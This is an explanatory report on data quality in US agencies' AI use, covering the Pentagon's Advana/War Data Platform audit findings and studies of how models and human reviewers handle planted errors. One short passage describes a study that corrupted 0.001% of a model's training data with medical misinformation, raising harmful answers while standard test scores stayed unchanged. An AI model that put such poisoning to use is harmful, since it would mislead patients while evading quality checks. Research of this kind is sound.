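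Because of the January memo, VA had already given the National Center for Patient Safety a place on a committee that assesses AI, and the center planned to add an AI category to the reporting system and teach staff when to use it. The category will help only if staff know that AI was involved, so VA also needs a way to tag AI-written text. In its response, VA promises "transparency mechanisms" but does not specify a tag in the patient's record.

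The guidance will also include penalties for inappropriate use. These could discourage careless copying, but also discourage clinicians from admitting that a chat tool contributed to a mistake. In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits VA's hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI recommended voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety incidents.

John Bartrum, the under secretary who signed the response in May, resigned in July, and John Figueroa became acting head of VHA, FedScoop reported. VA's chief AI officer announced his departure in March. Their successors will have to write the guidance while VA expands its use of the scribes and doubles the pace of its records rollout.

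## The Pentagon's central data platform

The US Department of Defense, which also uses the name Department of War (DoW), tracks its money, spare parts and staff in a large number of separate business systems, many of which cannot exchange data. It copies data from hundreds of them into one repository called Advana, short for "advancing analytics". Officials now want to use Advana to supply data to AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. They also want it to help the department pass its financial audit, which it has failed every year since 2018.

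Congress required a central repository in a December 2017 law. By June 2024, Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, drew on 437 source systems. The department's inspector general reported in *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) that Advana held about 65.7 million gigabytes in May 2025.

### From Advana to the War Data Platform

Advana began in the office of the department's chief financial officer, whose staff struggled to combine figures from separate systems. It later moved to the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) and took in data on logistics, readiness and many other subjects. In 2021 Booz Allen Hamilton won a $647 million contract to expand it. In 2024 the department planned to spend up to $15 billion on follow-on contracts over ten years, but it canceled the draft tender in 2025.

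An unnamed official told Defense One that contract staff had also fallen by 80% and that turnover was close to 60% (*Pentagon reductions set back critical AI-data platform*, 2025). No auditor has published figures that confirm this.

Deputy Defense Secretary Stephen Feinberg split Advana into three programs in the Department of War's January 2026 memo, *Transforming Advana to Accelerate Artificial Intelligence and Enhance Auditability*. The War Data Platform gives AI agents and other software standardized access to data across the department. Advana for Financial Management supports the audit, and a third team moves the remaining applications to the new platform or shuts them down.

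The platform now supplies AI systems and agents with data from more than 700 sources, according to DefenseScoop's *War Data Platform integration plans under scrutiny* (2026). In June the government gave Accenture Federal Services a five-year contract worth up to $821 million to connect these sources. An anonymous former senior defense official complained that the department had hired the same type of firm that caused the original problems. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, asked why the earlier contracts had not produced an integrated set of data for military planning. A Pentagon official replied that the new contract calls for measurable results within six months.

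### What the inspector general tested

The inspector general's auditors worked from July 2024 to November 2025, so they examined the platform before the split. They left out 50 financial systems, which private accounting firms audit every year, and looked at how data arrived from the other 387. They tested 20 controls from a catalog by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for the US government.

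The CDAO applied 16 of the controls the same way across the platform. The other four partly depended on the source system, so the auditors examined them for the Safety-Integrated Risk Information System, the Hypori Halo platform and the Global Decision Support System. They chose these systems based on factors such as the number of records and how often people used the data. The sample was not random, so the results may not hold for the other 384 systems.

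The auditors rated 15 controls effective and five not effective. Ten of the 15 effective controls require only that the office have written policies and procedures. Of the ten controls that require more, five were not effective.

| Safeguard | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the owner of each source system | Missing for 78 of 387 systems (20%) |
| Request forms for users with special access | 26 of 29 forms did not support the access |
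| Reviews of user accounts | No regular review of ordinary accounts; 14 contractors' forms had passed their expiry dates, one of them in 2019 |
| Checks on incoming data | None across the platform for non-financial systems |
| Error notices to source system owners | Owners had to sign up for them, and the office had not told them how |

The 29 users with special access could change an interface's settings or affect how the platform processed the data. The auditors did not test whether the 14 contractors had received extensions, so some may still have needed their access.

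The agreements record who must correct and resend a badly formatted file. The Global Decision Support System sent data to Advana for almost three years, from November 2021 to October 2024, before its owner and the CDAO signed an agreement.

CDAO officials said that they had not thought the NIST requirements applied to every source system, and that staff shortages and turnover had contributed to the failures. The auditors replied that department policy allows no exceptions. The 2025 staff cuts cannot explain all the failures, since some, such as the missing agreement from 2021, came before the cuts.

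The auditors reviewed checks on the data but did not test whether the data in the source systems or Advana's output was accurate, so their findings do not include an error rate. They warned that leaders could make misinformed decisions, for instance about refilling munitions stocks, but did not document a case of this. Senior leaders' staff could give the auditors only a few examples of leaders who routinely used Advana's non-financial data.

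### How a partial transfer passes for a complete one

Suppose 20 depots each hold 1,000 missiles, and each sends the platform a nightly file with one row per missile. If one depot's file fails to arrive, the platform lists only 19,000 missiles. Every row has a valid serial number and location, and no field is blank. A planner who asks for the total gets 19,000, which is believable.

The error is even harder to see if the platform keeps a depot's old rows until a new file replaces them. If the depot that sent no file shipped 400 missiles that afternoon, the true total is 19,600, but the platform still shows the previous day's 20,000.

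The usual remedy is for the sending system to include a row count, which the receiving system compares with the number of rows that arrived. The platform also needs a list of expected files, because if a file never arrives, its row count may not arrive either. Even then, checking only the grand total can miss errors. If the platform misses one depot's file and loads another's twice, it will still have the expected 20,000 rows. GAO's manual for auditing information systems, which the inspector general's auditors used, therefore also calls for controls against processing a file more than once.

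The auditors gave character length, acceptable values and format as examples of what a validation check covers. All 19,000 rows would pass such checks, which examine only the data that arrived. Finding the missing 1,000 rows requires comparing that data with the source.

Advana generated a message when a transfer failed but did not automatically send it to the owner of the source system. The auditors found at least one system that was not receiving these messages. In the example, depot staff would believe they had sent their stock figures, and the planner would believe all of them had arrived.

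An AI agent that just adds up the rows will report 19,000 as readily as 20,000. A capable agent with the previous day's figures might notice that the total had fallen by exactly one depot's stock. If the platform had kept the old rows, the total would not show this drop.

Although platform-wide checks were missing, users had built their own for all three systems in the sample. The auditors could not say whether users of other systems had done the same.

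### Management's reply

The inspector general made 12 recommendations. The deputy under secretary for research and engineering, who replied for the CDAO, accepted seven at least in principle and rejected four. The public version of the report leaves out the reply to the remaining one. The inspector general considered only two of the 12 resolved.

Six of the seven recommendations that management accepted concern user accounts. The four it rejected would have required the CDAO to:

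- sign agreements with the owners of the 78 systems
- develop checks on incoming data with the system owners
- notify those owners automatically of interface errors
- tell users which controls were missing, and display a banner warning that the data may be inaccurate or incomplete

Management argued that Advana is a set of tools and that the auditors had mistaken it for a set of curated data. More than 10,000 people can manage connections on the platform, mostly by writing their own code, and each connection needs different checks. In management's view, the staff who look after a source system know its data best, so they should supply the quality rules, and the users who build the connection should apply them. Management also said that "every major DoW data source system contains inaccurate or incomplete data" and that validating these systems was beyond the program's scope.

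Management has a point about rules that need expert knowledge, since a central team cannot tell whether 1,000 missiles is a sensible number for a given depot. But counting rows requires no such knowledge, and the platform could do it in much the same way for every regular feed. The case against the banner is even weaker. If the CDAO knows that every major source has errors, a warning would take little effort, and a planner may not know about the errors. The auditors had also said that, for expensive controls, the office could instead document that it accepted the risk.

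A week after the report came out, CDAO head Cameron Stanley told a House subcommittee that the War Data Platform is the "single source of truth" for warfighting and intelligence. People who hear that phrase will probably expect checked data. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), he also credited the platform's team with supporting US operations against Iran. In June he said the platform had added dozens of new feeds in real time. Feeds added that quickly need automatic checks more than older ones do, because nobody has had time to learn their quirks.

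Stanley also told the subcommittee that the department had deployed more than 60,000 AI agents through GenAI.mil, its official platform for commercial AI models. His examples were agents that look up laws and replace manuals, and those would not need the War Data Platform. Agents that plan repairs or order parts would depend on it much more.

### Bulldozers with impossible mileage

Interface controls can confirm that a number arrived intact but not that a mechanic typed it correctly. In *Dirty Data* (Callahan, Canchola and colleagues, 2026), six Army captains, most of them data scientists or analysts at the Army's Artificial Intelligence Integration Center, analyzed 196,516 observations from the records of 4,097 Caterpillar D7 bulldozers. They judged more than 82% of the observations useless. Roughly 62% of the bulldozers had obvious anomalies in their records, such as an odometer reading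 lower than the previous one.

The captains only outlined their method and did not publish the rule they used to classify an observation as "useless". Later in the article they apply the 82% to the bulldozers' records instead of the observations, so it is unclear which share they measured.

The 62% figure sounds as if most readings were wrong, but a small error rate could produce it. The bulldozers had about 48 observations each on average. If 2% of readings were wrong, independently of one another, the chance that a bulldozer had at least one wrong reading would be

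1 − 0.98⁴⁸ ≈ 0.62.

The 82% must therefore have another explanation. The captains may have discarded a bulldozer's entire history if it contained an anomaly, which alone would remove about 62% of the observations. Other faults, such as blank or repeated readings, could account for the rest. "Useless" presumably means useless for predicting breakdowns, and the same records might be good enough for counting the Army's bulldozers.

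The study gives detailed figures only for the D7 bulldozer, though the captains wrote that they saw similar problems across the Army's ground vehicles. Bulldozers generally travel between sites on trailers, so soldiers may record their mileage less carefully than a truck's.

The captains also examined a month of maintenance labor records. More than half of the entries were for 0.1 or 0.2 hours (6 or 12 minutes), although many of the jobs should take several hours according to the technical manuals. Soldiers have to log hours every day, and the Army assesses commanders each quarter on how fully they use their mechanics, but the person entering the hours rarely benefits from getting them right. The captains suspect that many soldiers enter an arbitrary number to satisfy the requirement.

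A few very large entries offset the tiny ones when the Army adds the hours. For example, if ten jobs should take three hours each, nine entries of 0.1 hours and one of 29.1 hours still average three hours. A commander's summary would look normal even though all ten entries were wrong. A model trained on those entries would learn that most repairs take six minutes.

A better model could repair some of these records. If a bulldozer's readings run 1,250, 12,900 and 1,300, somebody probably added a zero to 1,290. That guess depends on good readings on either side, so it is much harder if most of the history is bad.

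The captains propose making accurate data entry useful to the person doing it. They point to an Army aviation tool that replaced mechanics' paper training records. It fills in repeated information, rejects some errors as they happen and shows mechanics their own progress. Units across Army aviation have adopted it, and its data were good enough for the developers to build a model that predicts mechanics' capability. The captains did not compare error rates before and after the tool was introduced, so the example is promising but does not establish that the tool reduced errors.

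### The plan for a clean audit

In a financial audit, a clean or "unmodified" opinion means that the accounts are fairly presented. Auditors issue an adverse opinion if the accounts are not fairly presented, and a disclaimer if they cannot get enough evidence to form an opinion. The Pentagon is the only one of 24 major federal agencies that has never received a clean opinion. DoW OIG (2026) issued a disclaimer for fiscal year 2025 because the department could not provide enough reliable evidence. It identified 26 material weaknesses, which are flaws in controls serious enough for a significant error in the accounts to go uncaught. Stone (2026) reported that the department failed its audit again in November 2026, for the ninth year in a row.

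The law requires a clean audit opinion by the end of 2028. In *DOD Financial Management* (2026), his May testimony to a House subcommittee, GAO's Asif Khan explained that the department had changed its method to meet that deadline. It previously concentrated on fixing its controls and will now concentrate on proving the largest figures in the accounts, with manual tests of large samples and AI tools where they help. DoW OIG's *Financial Statement Audit Opinions for FY 2025* (2026) summarized the department's goal as "Passing the audit, not perfection."

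The two methods give different kinds of assurance. If a warehouse record lists 5,000 engines, auditors can test the process that records every engine coming in and going out. If that process is sound, the record will probably still be right next month. Auditors can instead count the engines on the last day of the fiscal year. The count can support a clean opinion on that day's figure, but it is weak evidence that the record will be right the following March. An AI agent that orders engines in March therefore depends on the recording process being sound.

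The department is copying its systems' data into the platform, and Jules Hurst, its chief financial officer, argues that there is no alternative in the time available. He told Vincent (2026, *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*) that the department cannot modernize all its systems in two years and that trying could delay the audit. It still wants to fix the weaknesses in the long term.

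The department receives recurring data feeds from 70 critical systems, which hold most of its financial data. Staff use Databricks software to combine these feeds, then Palantir's Foundry to match transactions and check that each one moved accurately and completely between systems. The department has also invested $200 million in AI agents and other automation, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026).

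Software that compares two systems cannot detect a purchase missing from both. Khan noted that the inspector general reported in 2025 that the department had not kept a complete set of its transactions. Physical counts can help where records are missing, and the department has sent more than 300 auditors to count stock in warehouses around the world. Hurst said their work was closing gaps in the F-35 fighter program, where the books did not match what was in the field.

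Khan welcomed the renewed effort but asked when the department would fix its underlying problems, since the plan delays important control repairs for at least two years. By the department's own count, it had resolved only one of the 17 weaknesses that most obstruct an audit. Khan also warned that pressure to pass the audit could tempt people to cut corners and raise the risk of fraud, and that having fewer separate accounts could make it harder to see how individual parts of the department are doing.

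The Marine Corps has received three clean opinions in a row, largely through manual testing, which shows that the method can work. Auditors tested about 26 million assets and made more than 70 site visits, yet the Marines hold only just over 1% of the department's assets. Auditing the whole department would take far more people and visits, though not a hundred times as many tests, because a good sample does not have to grow in proportion to the assets it represents. The department expects to spend $1.7 billion on audit support in fiscal year 2027. The Marine Corps still has seven material weaknesses, three of them in its IT systems, which fits Khan's concern that a clean opinion can leave the faults in place.

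Hurst expects clean opinions to cover about 56% of the department's assets by February 2027, the first time they would cover a majority. That figure includes some opinions that auditors had not yet issued in November.

### Errors that came to light when systems were joined

Comparing records has helped the Army find mistakes. Its new system, Army Fiscal Frontline, is separate from the War Data Platform but does a similar job for the Army's finances. Natasha Anderson, the Army's director of financial operations and accounting, gave examples in a Reuters story carried by Army Times.

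The Army tracks its property in one system and repairs in another. Staff who entered a vehicle's serial number by hand during maintenance sometimes typed the letter O instead of a zero. The maintenance system then treated the vehicle as a new one, so the Army appeared to own more vehicles than it did. For example, a truck with the serial number 407 might also appear as 4O7 after a repair. Each entry would look reasonable on its own, and the duplicate would become obvious only when somebody compared the two lists and saw that one truck had no purchase history.

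Officials also found property records with extra zeros. An extra zero turns a barracks of 20,000 square feet into one of 200,000, and the Army uses these figures to decide how much money a base gets for repairs. Other records listed stock that units had already used up.

The Army wants to use machine learning to flag such errors before they reach the accounts. A simple rule would probably catch the letter O just as well, by rejecting any serial number that is not on the property list and asking the mechanic to check it. Machine learning could be more useful for floor areas, where a model can learn the usual size of a barracks and flag one that is ten times larger.

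GAO estimated that expanded use of Advana, the Pentagon's central data platform, helped the department avoid at least $5.5 billion in improper payments between 2020 and June 2023. Audits have also helped parts of the department, which from 2019 to 2023 reported finding more than $16 billion in assets and stock that they had not been tracking.

### Why the platform could pass one review and fail another

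In September 2026 the Department of War announced that the War Data Platform had received a clean opinion in a SOC 1 Type 2 examination. In this type of examination, outside accountants test whether a service provider's controls over financial reporting are well designed and worked throughout a set period. The result was an improvement on fiscal year 2025, when the opinion on Advana was adverse, as a senior official confirmed to DefenseScoop (*Advana updates left out of annual Pentagon financial report*).

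The clean opinion seems to contradict the inspector general's report from four months earlier, but the two reviews covered different things.

| | Inspector general's audit | SOC 1 Type 2 examination |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 387 non-financial source systems | Data for the financial accounts |
| Controls | 20 security controls, including agreements, access and checks on incoming data | Controls over financial reporting |
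| Period | Audit work from July 2024 to November 2025 | November 17, 2025 to June 30, 2026 |
| Result | Five of 20 controls not effective | Clean opinion |

The auditors had noted that the CDAO ran checks on data from financial systems but left other data to its owners and users, so the same platform could have good controls on a payment file and weak ones on a list of spare parts. The dates also barely overlap, so the department could have fixed some problems in between. The turnaround suggests that it can repair its controls fairly quickly when it has a deadline and an outside examiner.

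The clean opinion is less reassuring about AI. An agent that forecasts repairs or moves supplies would rely largely on readiness and logistics data, the kind the inspector general examined. The CDAO would need a similar examination of those data to show that their controls work too. The department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Newsroom America.

The line between financial and other data may also be less clear than the two reviews suggest. The inspector general counted 50 financial systems in 2024, while the department now draws on 70 critical systems for its audit. The list of financial systems may have grown, or some of the 70 may be systems that the inspector general classed as non-financial, since the accounts include the value of vehicles, buildings and spare parts. In the second case, the missing checks on incoming data could affect the 2028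 audit as well as the AI agents.

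## Experiments on capable models and faulty data

Unlike auditors, experimenters can plant a known error in a file and count how often a model or a person finds it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers did this with clinical notes, databases and AI advice, and some compared weaker models with stronger ones. Few of these tests used an agency's own records, so they are better evidence of how models and people behave than of how often a given agency makes mistakes.

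### How far a better model can help

Suppose a share d of an agency's records is wrong, and the AI errs on a share m of the correct ones. If a wrong record always produces a wrong answer, the share of right answers is

accuracy = (1 − d)(1 − m).

If one record in five is wrong and the model errs on 20% of the correct ones, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. A better model that errs on only 2% of the correct records raises accuracy to 0.8 × 0.98 = 78.4%, and the share of errors that come from bad records rises from 56% to 93%. Even a perfect model would reach only 80%.

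A model can get past the 80% ceiling if it flags records that look wrong and refers them to a person. If it refers a share q of the bad records and staff resolve those cases correctly, only d(1 − q) pass unseen, and

accuracy = 1 − d(1 − q) − (1 − d)m.

The table applies this to 1,000 cases, 200 of which have a bad record.

| | Weaker model (m = 20%) | Better model (m = 2%) | Better model that refers half of the bad records |
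|---|---|---|---|
| Bad records that pass unseen | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Correct records the model gets wrong | 160 | 16 | 16 |
| Accuracy | 64% | 78.4% | 88.4% |
| Share of errors that come from bad records | 56% | 93% | 86% |

Referring half of the bad records prevents 100 errors, while eliminating the better model's remaining mistakes would prevent only 16. Once a model handles correct records well, an agency with poor data has more to gain from referring more of its bad records (a higher q) than from further reducing the model's mistakes on correct ones (a lower m).

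A model could reach a q of 100% by referring every case, but that would save staff no work, so the number of false alarms matters too. If the model also refers a share f of the correct records, staff receive dq + (1 − d)f of all cases.

The formulas are simplifications. Some wrong entries never affect the answer, and staff do not resolve every referral correctly.

### Planted errors in clinical notes

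*MEDEC* (Ben Abacha, Yim and Fu, 2024), the best-known test of this kind, uses 3,848 clinical texts. Each text is either correct or contains one error, for example in the diagnosis or the choice of drug. One text reports high activity of an enzyme linked to gout, but the diagnosis has been changed to homocystinuria, a different disorder.

*Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested whether ten models could tell if each of 925 test texts contained an error. For some of the models, an automated method also rewrote the prompt based on the mistakes it found in training examples. The scores below are the share of texts each reader judged correctly, and guessing would score about 50%.

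| Reader | All 925 texts | Hospital notes only (328) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5 | 66.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, rewritten prompt | 69.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5, rewritten prompt | 78.5% | 72.9% |
| First doctor | 79.6% | 76.0% |
| Second doctor | 71.6% | 77.2% |

Larger models generally did better, but the prompt mattered about as much. Qwen3-32B with a rewritten prompt outscored GPT-5 with the standard one, though the smallest model gained nothing from the rewritten prompt. Rankings also depended on the texts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 71.9% on the hospital notes, well above GPT-5 with the same standard prompt, but did worse than GPT-5 on the exam-style texts. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

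The percentages combine detection and false alarms, so they cannot be used as q. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured detection and false alarms separately on 300 of the same texts in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. A GPT-family model run without extra reasoning detected 51% of the errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct texts.

At those rates, the model would refer about 103 bad records and 80 good ones in the example of 1,000 cases, and 97 bad records would pass. As with fraud flags, most referrals would be false alarms if errors were rare. With 2% of the records wrong, the model would refer 10 bad ones and 98 good ones.

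Models can also build on a planted detail. For *Multi-model assurance analysis* (2025), Omar, Sorin, Collins and colleagues wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated detail. One example, given in HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*, is a nonexistent blood test called "serum neurostatin". The six models tested elaborated on the false detail in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. A one-line warning that the information might be wrong cut the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best performer, from 53% to 23%. GPT-4o is now old, but the result suggests that simple instructions can raise q.

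An error can also pass from one AI-written note to the next, as it could when clinicians paste old notes into VA's chat tools. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested this with 300 hospital admissions from a research database that predates AI-written notes. One model reworded a passage in each patient's record, then produced a second version that added a possible diagnosis the record did not support. Another model summarized the hospital stay from each version. The two versions differed only in the added diagnosis, so when it appeared in a summary, the researchers could attribute it to the planted text.

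The main summarizing model, Gemma-4-26B, repeated the diagnosis in 24.6% of cases when it was related to the patient's main illness and in 16.1% when it was not. Five other models repeated related diagnoses in 6% to 31% of cases and unrelated ones in 3% to 24%. The models almost always presented the diagnosis as a possibility, and the usual quality scores barely changed.

A clinician who reviewed 24 of the cases judged that only 14 contained an unsupported diagnosis. Seven of those 14 diagnoses reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of them were likely to cause unnecessary tests or change the patient's care. The researchers tested only models with downloadable weights, not the strongest commercial models.

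*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an earlier experiment in which Alber and colleagues corrupted a model's training data instead of the records, replacing 0.001% of it with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests stayed the same. An agency checking only general quality scores would have missed the problem in both experiments.

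### Outdated, conflicting and scattered data

AI agents usually get their facts by querying a database or another program. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents by giving them identical responses from such tools, with faults planted in the responses. Some faults produced an error message. In others, the tool returned outdated, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data with no error message. All five agents did worst on these silent faults.

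| Agent | Silent data faults | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 29 of 40 | 76 of 80 | 105 of 120 |
| Llama | 13 of 40 | 64 of 80 | 77 of 120 |

DeepSeek, the stronger agent, handled bad data much better than Llama, so q can rise with capability. Silent faults still accounted for a larger share of DeepSeek's lost points (11 of 15, or 73%) than of Llama's (27 of 43, or 63%). The accuracy model predicts this shift, but it is much smaller here than in the worked example because DeepSeek caught most of the faults.

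In one test, the researchers asked for India's current population and planted a figure from the 2011 census. Three agents reported it as current. The other two gave the latest figure, but only because they saw the year in the data. An undated entry in a benefits file or a medication list would give even a careful agent no such clue.

An agent can also err by relying on what it learned in training instead of a correct record. In *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026), researchers changed selected facts in databases and tested models on the same kinds of questions with the original and altered versions. The models did worse on the altered versions, and the gap grew when a question required combining tables or reasoning about dates. Stronger models were more accurate overall but still did not reliably follow the data they were given. A benefits agent with this weakness might calculate a payment from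 last year's rate even though the agency's table contains the new one.

The right response depends on why two sources disagree. If one is out of date, the agent should use the newer one. If experts hold different opinions, it should report both. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) proposes sorting conflicts between documents by type, since most earlier tests covered only one type. If two agencies hold different birth dates for the same person, the agent cannot tell which is right without further evidence, so it should refer the case.

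Conflicts are harder to spot when the data sit in several systems. In *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) studied how companies in six industries use data agents, then wrote 104 questions that reflect the difficulties they found, including duplicated and inconsistent entries and facts buried in free text. The questions cover 17 datasets in four database systems. In results from March 2026, the best agent answered 57% correctly on a single try, and newer models probably do better. The score combines mistakes caused by bad data with ordinary mistakes in writing queries, so it can't be used as a value for q.

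### Using models to repair records

An agency could let the model correct bad records instead of referring them. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning or Recalling?*, gave eight models tables of hospitals, films and beers that contained known errors. In the hospital table, for instance, the letter x had replaced other characters in names and numbers.

Models may have learned about real hospitals in training, so a correct repair could come from memory. To test this, the researchers also replaced the names in the tables with invented ones and kept the errors in the same places. Some invented names combined English words, and others were meaningless syllables. The scores below cover repairs to the columns that identify a hospital. They combine the share of errors a model fixed with the share of its edits that were right, and a perfect score is 1.

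| Model | Real names | Invented names from English words | Invented names from syllables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

Larger Qwen models were much better at repairing records of real hospitals, but they stayed near zero on names the researchers had built from syllables. GPT-6.1-Sol did well on those names because the researchers had used only 24 syllables. It restored 74 of the 95 names that could be determined from this set, but only 6 of 97 damaged digits, which followed no such pattern.

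An AI company's training data won't include most of the people in a benefits file, so the invented names are probably a better guide to how a model would repair such records. A damaged Social Security number is also more like the digits than the syllable names. Models found errors more reliably than they fixed them. With syllable names, DeepSeek scored 0.73 for detection and 0.16 for repair. This favors using a model to flag doubtful entries for a person to correct.

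Other copies of the same record can supply the right value. Baran, an older cleaning program that is not a language model, scored 0.91 to 0.93 on the hospital table whatever the names, when it was given the whole table and the locations of the wrong cells. The table listed each hospital several times, so a correct copy was often available. Agencies that hold duplicate records may be able to correct errors this way, unless the duplicates share the error.

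The researchers also measured how often models overwrite values they should keep. They listed Stanley Kubrick as the director of *Taken*, which Pierre Morel directed, made similar changes to 56 other films, and treated the new names as correct for the test. The four commercial models were told to fix errors and leave correct cells alone, and they restored the real director for 68% to 100% of the films.

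When the prompt told the models to trust the table over their own knowledge, GPT-6.1-Sol no longer overwrote any directors. GLM-5.3 still did so for 10 of the 57 films, DeepSeek for 12 and Qwen3.8-Max for 23. The larger Qwen2.5 models were not safer than the smallest. With the ordinary prompt, the 7B version overwrote 13% of the directors of films it knew, while the 14B and 32B versions overwrote about 70%.

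The control test is more relevant to government records, because models know much less about private individuals than about famous films. Restoring a famous film's true director is also not a serious fault. The control test used invented film titles, so the models had no fact to recall, but they still changed the director for 2 to 14 of the 57 films (4% to 25%). When the prompt told them to trust the table, they changed at most 3.

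These rates matter because correct values usually far outnumber wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 values are wrong, a model that fixes half of them removes 100 errors, but it adds as many if it also corrupts 12.5% of the 800 correct values. If only 20 are wrong, fixing half removes 10 errors, and corrupting about 1% of the correct values cancels the gain. Automatic repair is therefore riskier for agencies with fairly good data. An agency can limit the risk by storing each repair as a proposal and keeping the original value.

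Some apparent overcorrections may reflect errors in the test's answer key. The hospital table's key put one hospital in the wrong county, and three commercial models lost points for correcting it. In a table of medical articles, a spreadsheet had apparently scrambled the dates in the key. A program written by DeepSeek earned credit for 461 repairs, of which 434 (94%) reproduced the scrambled dates. An agency that tests a repair tool against its system of record could likewise reward the tool for copying old errors.

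Simple rules are sometimes enough, and probably would be for the Army's duplicate vehicles. *When Do LLMs Actually Help With Data Quality?* (Shrestha, 2026) compared a language model with fixed rules on product data. In deciding whether two listings described the same product, the rules scored 0.950 and the model 0.948, on the same kind of scale as above. The model was better at finding listings with the wrong brand, scoring 0.833 to the rules' 0.721, because it could use information about which companies make which products. A change to the matching prompt looked good on a small sample but lowered the model's score on the full data to 0.914.

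AI agents have more trouble fixing errors that spread across many rows than a single odd value. In *Exploring LLM Agents for Cleaning Tabular Machine Learning Datasets* (2025), researchers corrupted training data and asked agents to clean it. The agents could fix individual values or rows, and they improved two of the three datasets. None recovered all the accuracy that a full repair would have brought.

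Models have also found real errors that nobody planted:

- In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Gemini and GPT models checked 28 recently updated cancer guidelines. They found a mistake in a scoring formula that could have placed high-risk leukemia patients in the low-risk group. The researchers also concluded that the models could not yet update guidelines well enough on their own.
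- *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared data that a model extracted from radiation oncology notes with the hospital's routine data. The model gave a different value in 8.6% of test cases. When people reviewed the test data, they found that about 7.5% of the hospital's own entries were wrong.
- In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, researchers found 18 real errors in three public collections of radiology reports. Half concerned the location in the body. The first version raised false alarms over dates and other details in the reports' headers, which stopped when the researchers removed the headers.

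These results support using models to compare a database with the documents behind it. The radiation oncology study also shows why people need to review the differences, since either side may be wrong.

### People who check the output

Agencies often answer concerns about bad output by saying that a person makes the final decision. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, test how well this safeguard works.

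In 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered judging AI output critically. The researchers gave half of them suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that these physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received error-free suggestions. About 70% of both groups consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. No group worked without AI, so the trial does not show whether physicians would have done better alone.

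Physicians also miss errors when their only task is to review a text. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, including outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. At least 65% of the physicians missed each error, and only one caught all four, but 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

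In an older experiment, experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

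The effect was much smaller in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgment. In 29, good advice corrected an error. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the risk when it was wrong must have been higher than 7%. Making their own estimate first may also have protected the experts, though the study did not test this. An agency could likewise ask staff to record a provisional decision before they see the AI's answer.

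The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work or if they viewed AI favorably.

Reviewers could miss a larger share of errors as models improve, because errors become rarer. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed a larger share of the cases they were looking for when those cases were less common. Asking more people did not help in the group where only 10% of items were such cases. If three reviewers each independently miss 60% of errors, a majority vote will miss about 65%. Acting on any single reviewer's objection would cut the misses to about 22% but produce more false alarms.

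Checking less can be a reasonable choice. A worker might stop checking when another minute is worth more than catching the errors it is likely to reveal. With a better model, the worker reaches that point sooner but leaves about as many errors behind. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, develops this argument mathematically and finds that, under some assumptions, slightly more errors get through with better models. Workers who overestimate the model check even less.

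A clearer display does not necessarily solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new screen that spelled out a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

Referring cases to people can also go wrong, although the accuracy model treats it as a complete solution. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which 259 clinicians decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Wrong AI predictions lowered their accuracy. When the system withheld those predictions, accuracy recovered only in part, and clinicians more often failed to treat patients who needed treatment. Missed treatment did not increase among clinicians who had used AI before. Some of the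 others may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that the patient was fine, so a system that refers a doubtful record should show which entry caused the doubt.

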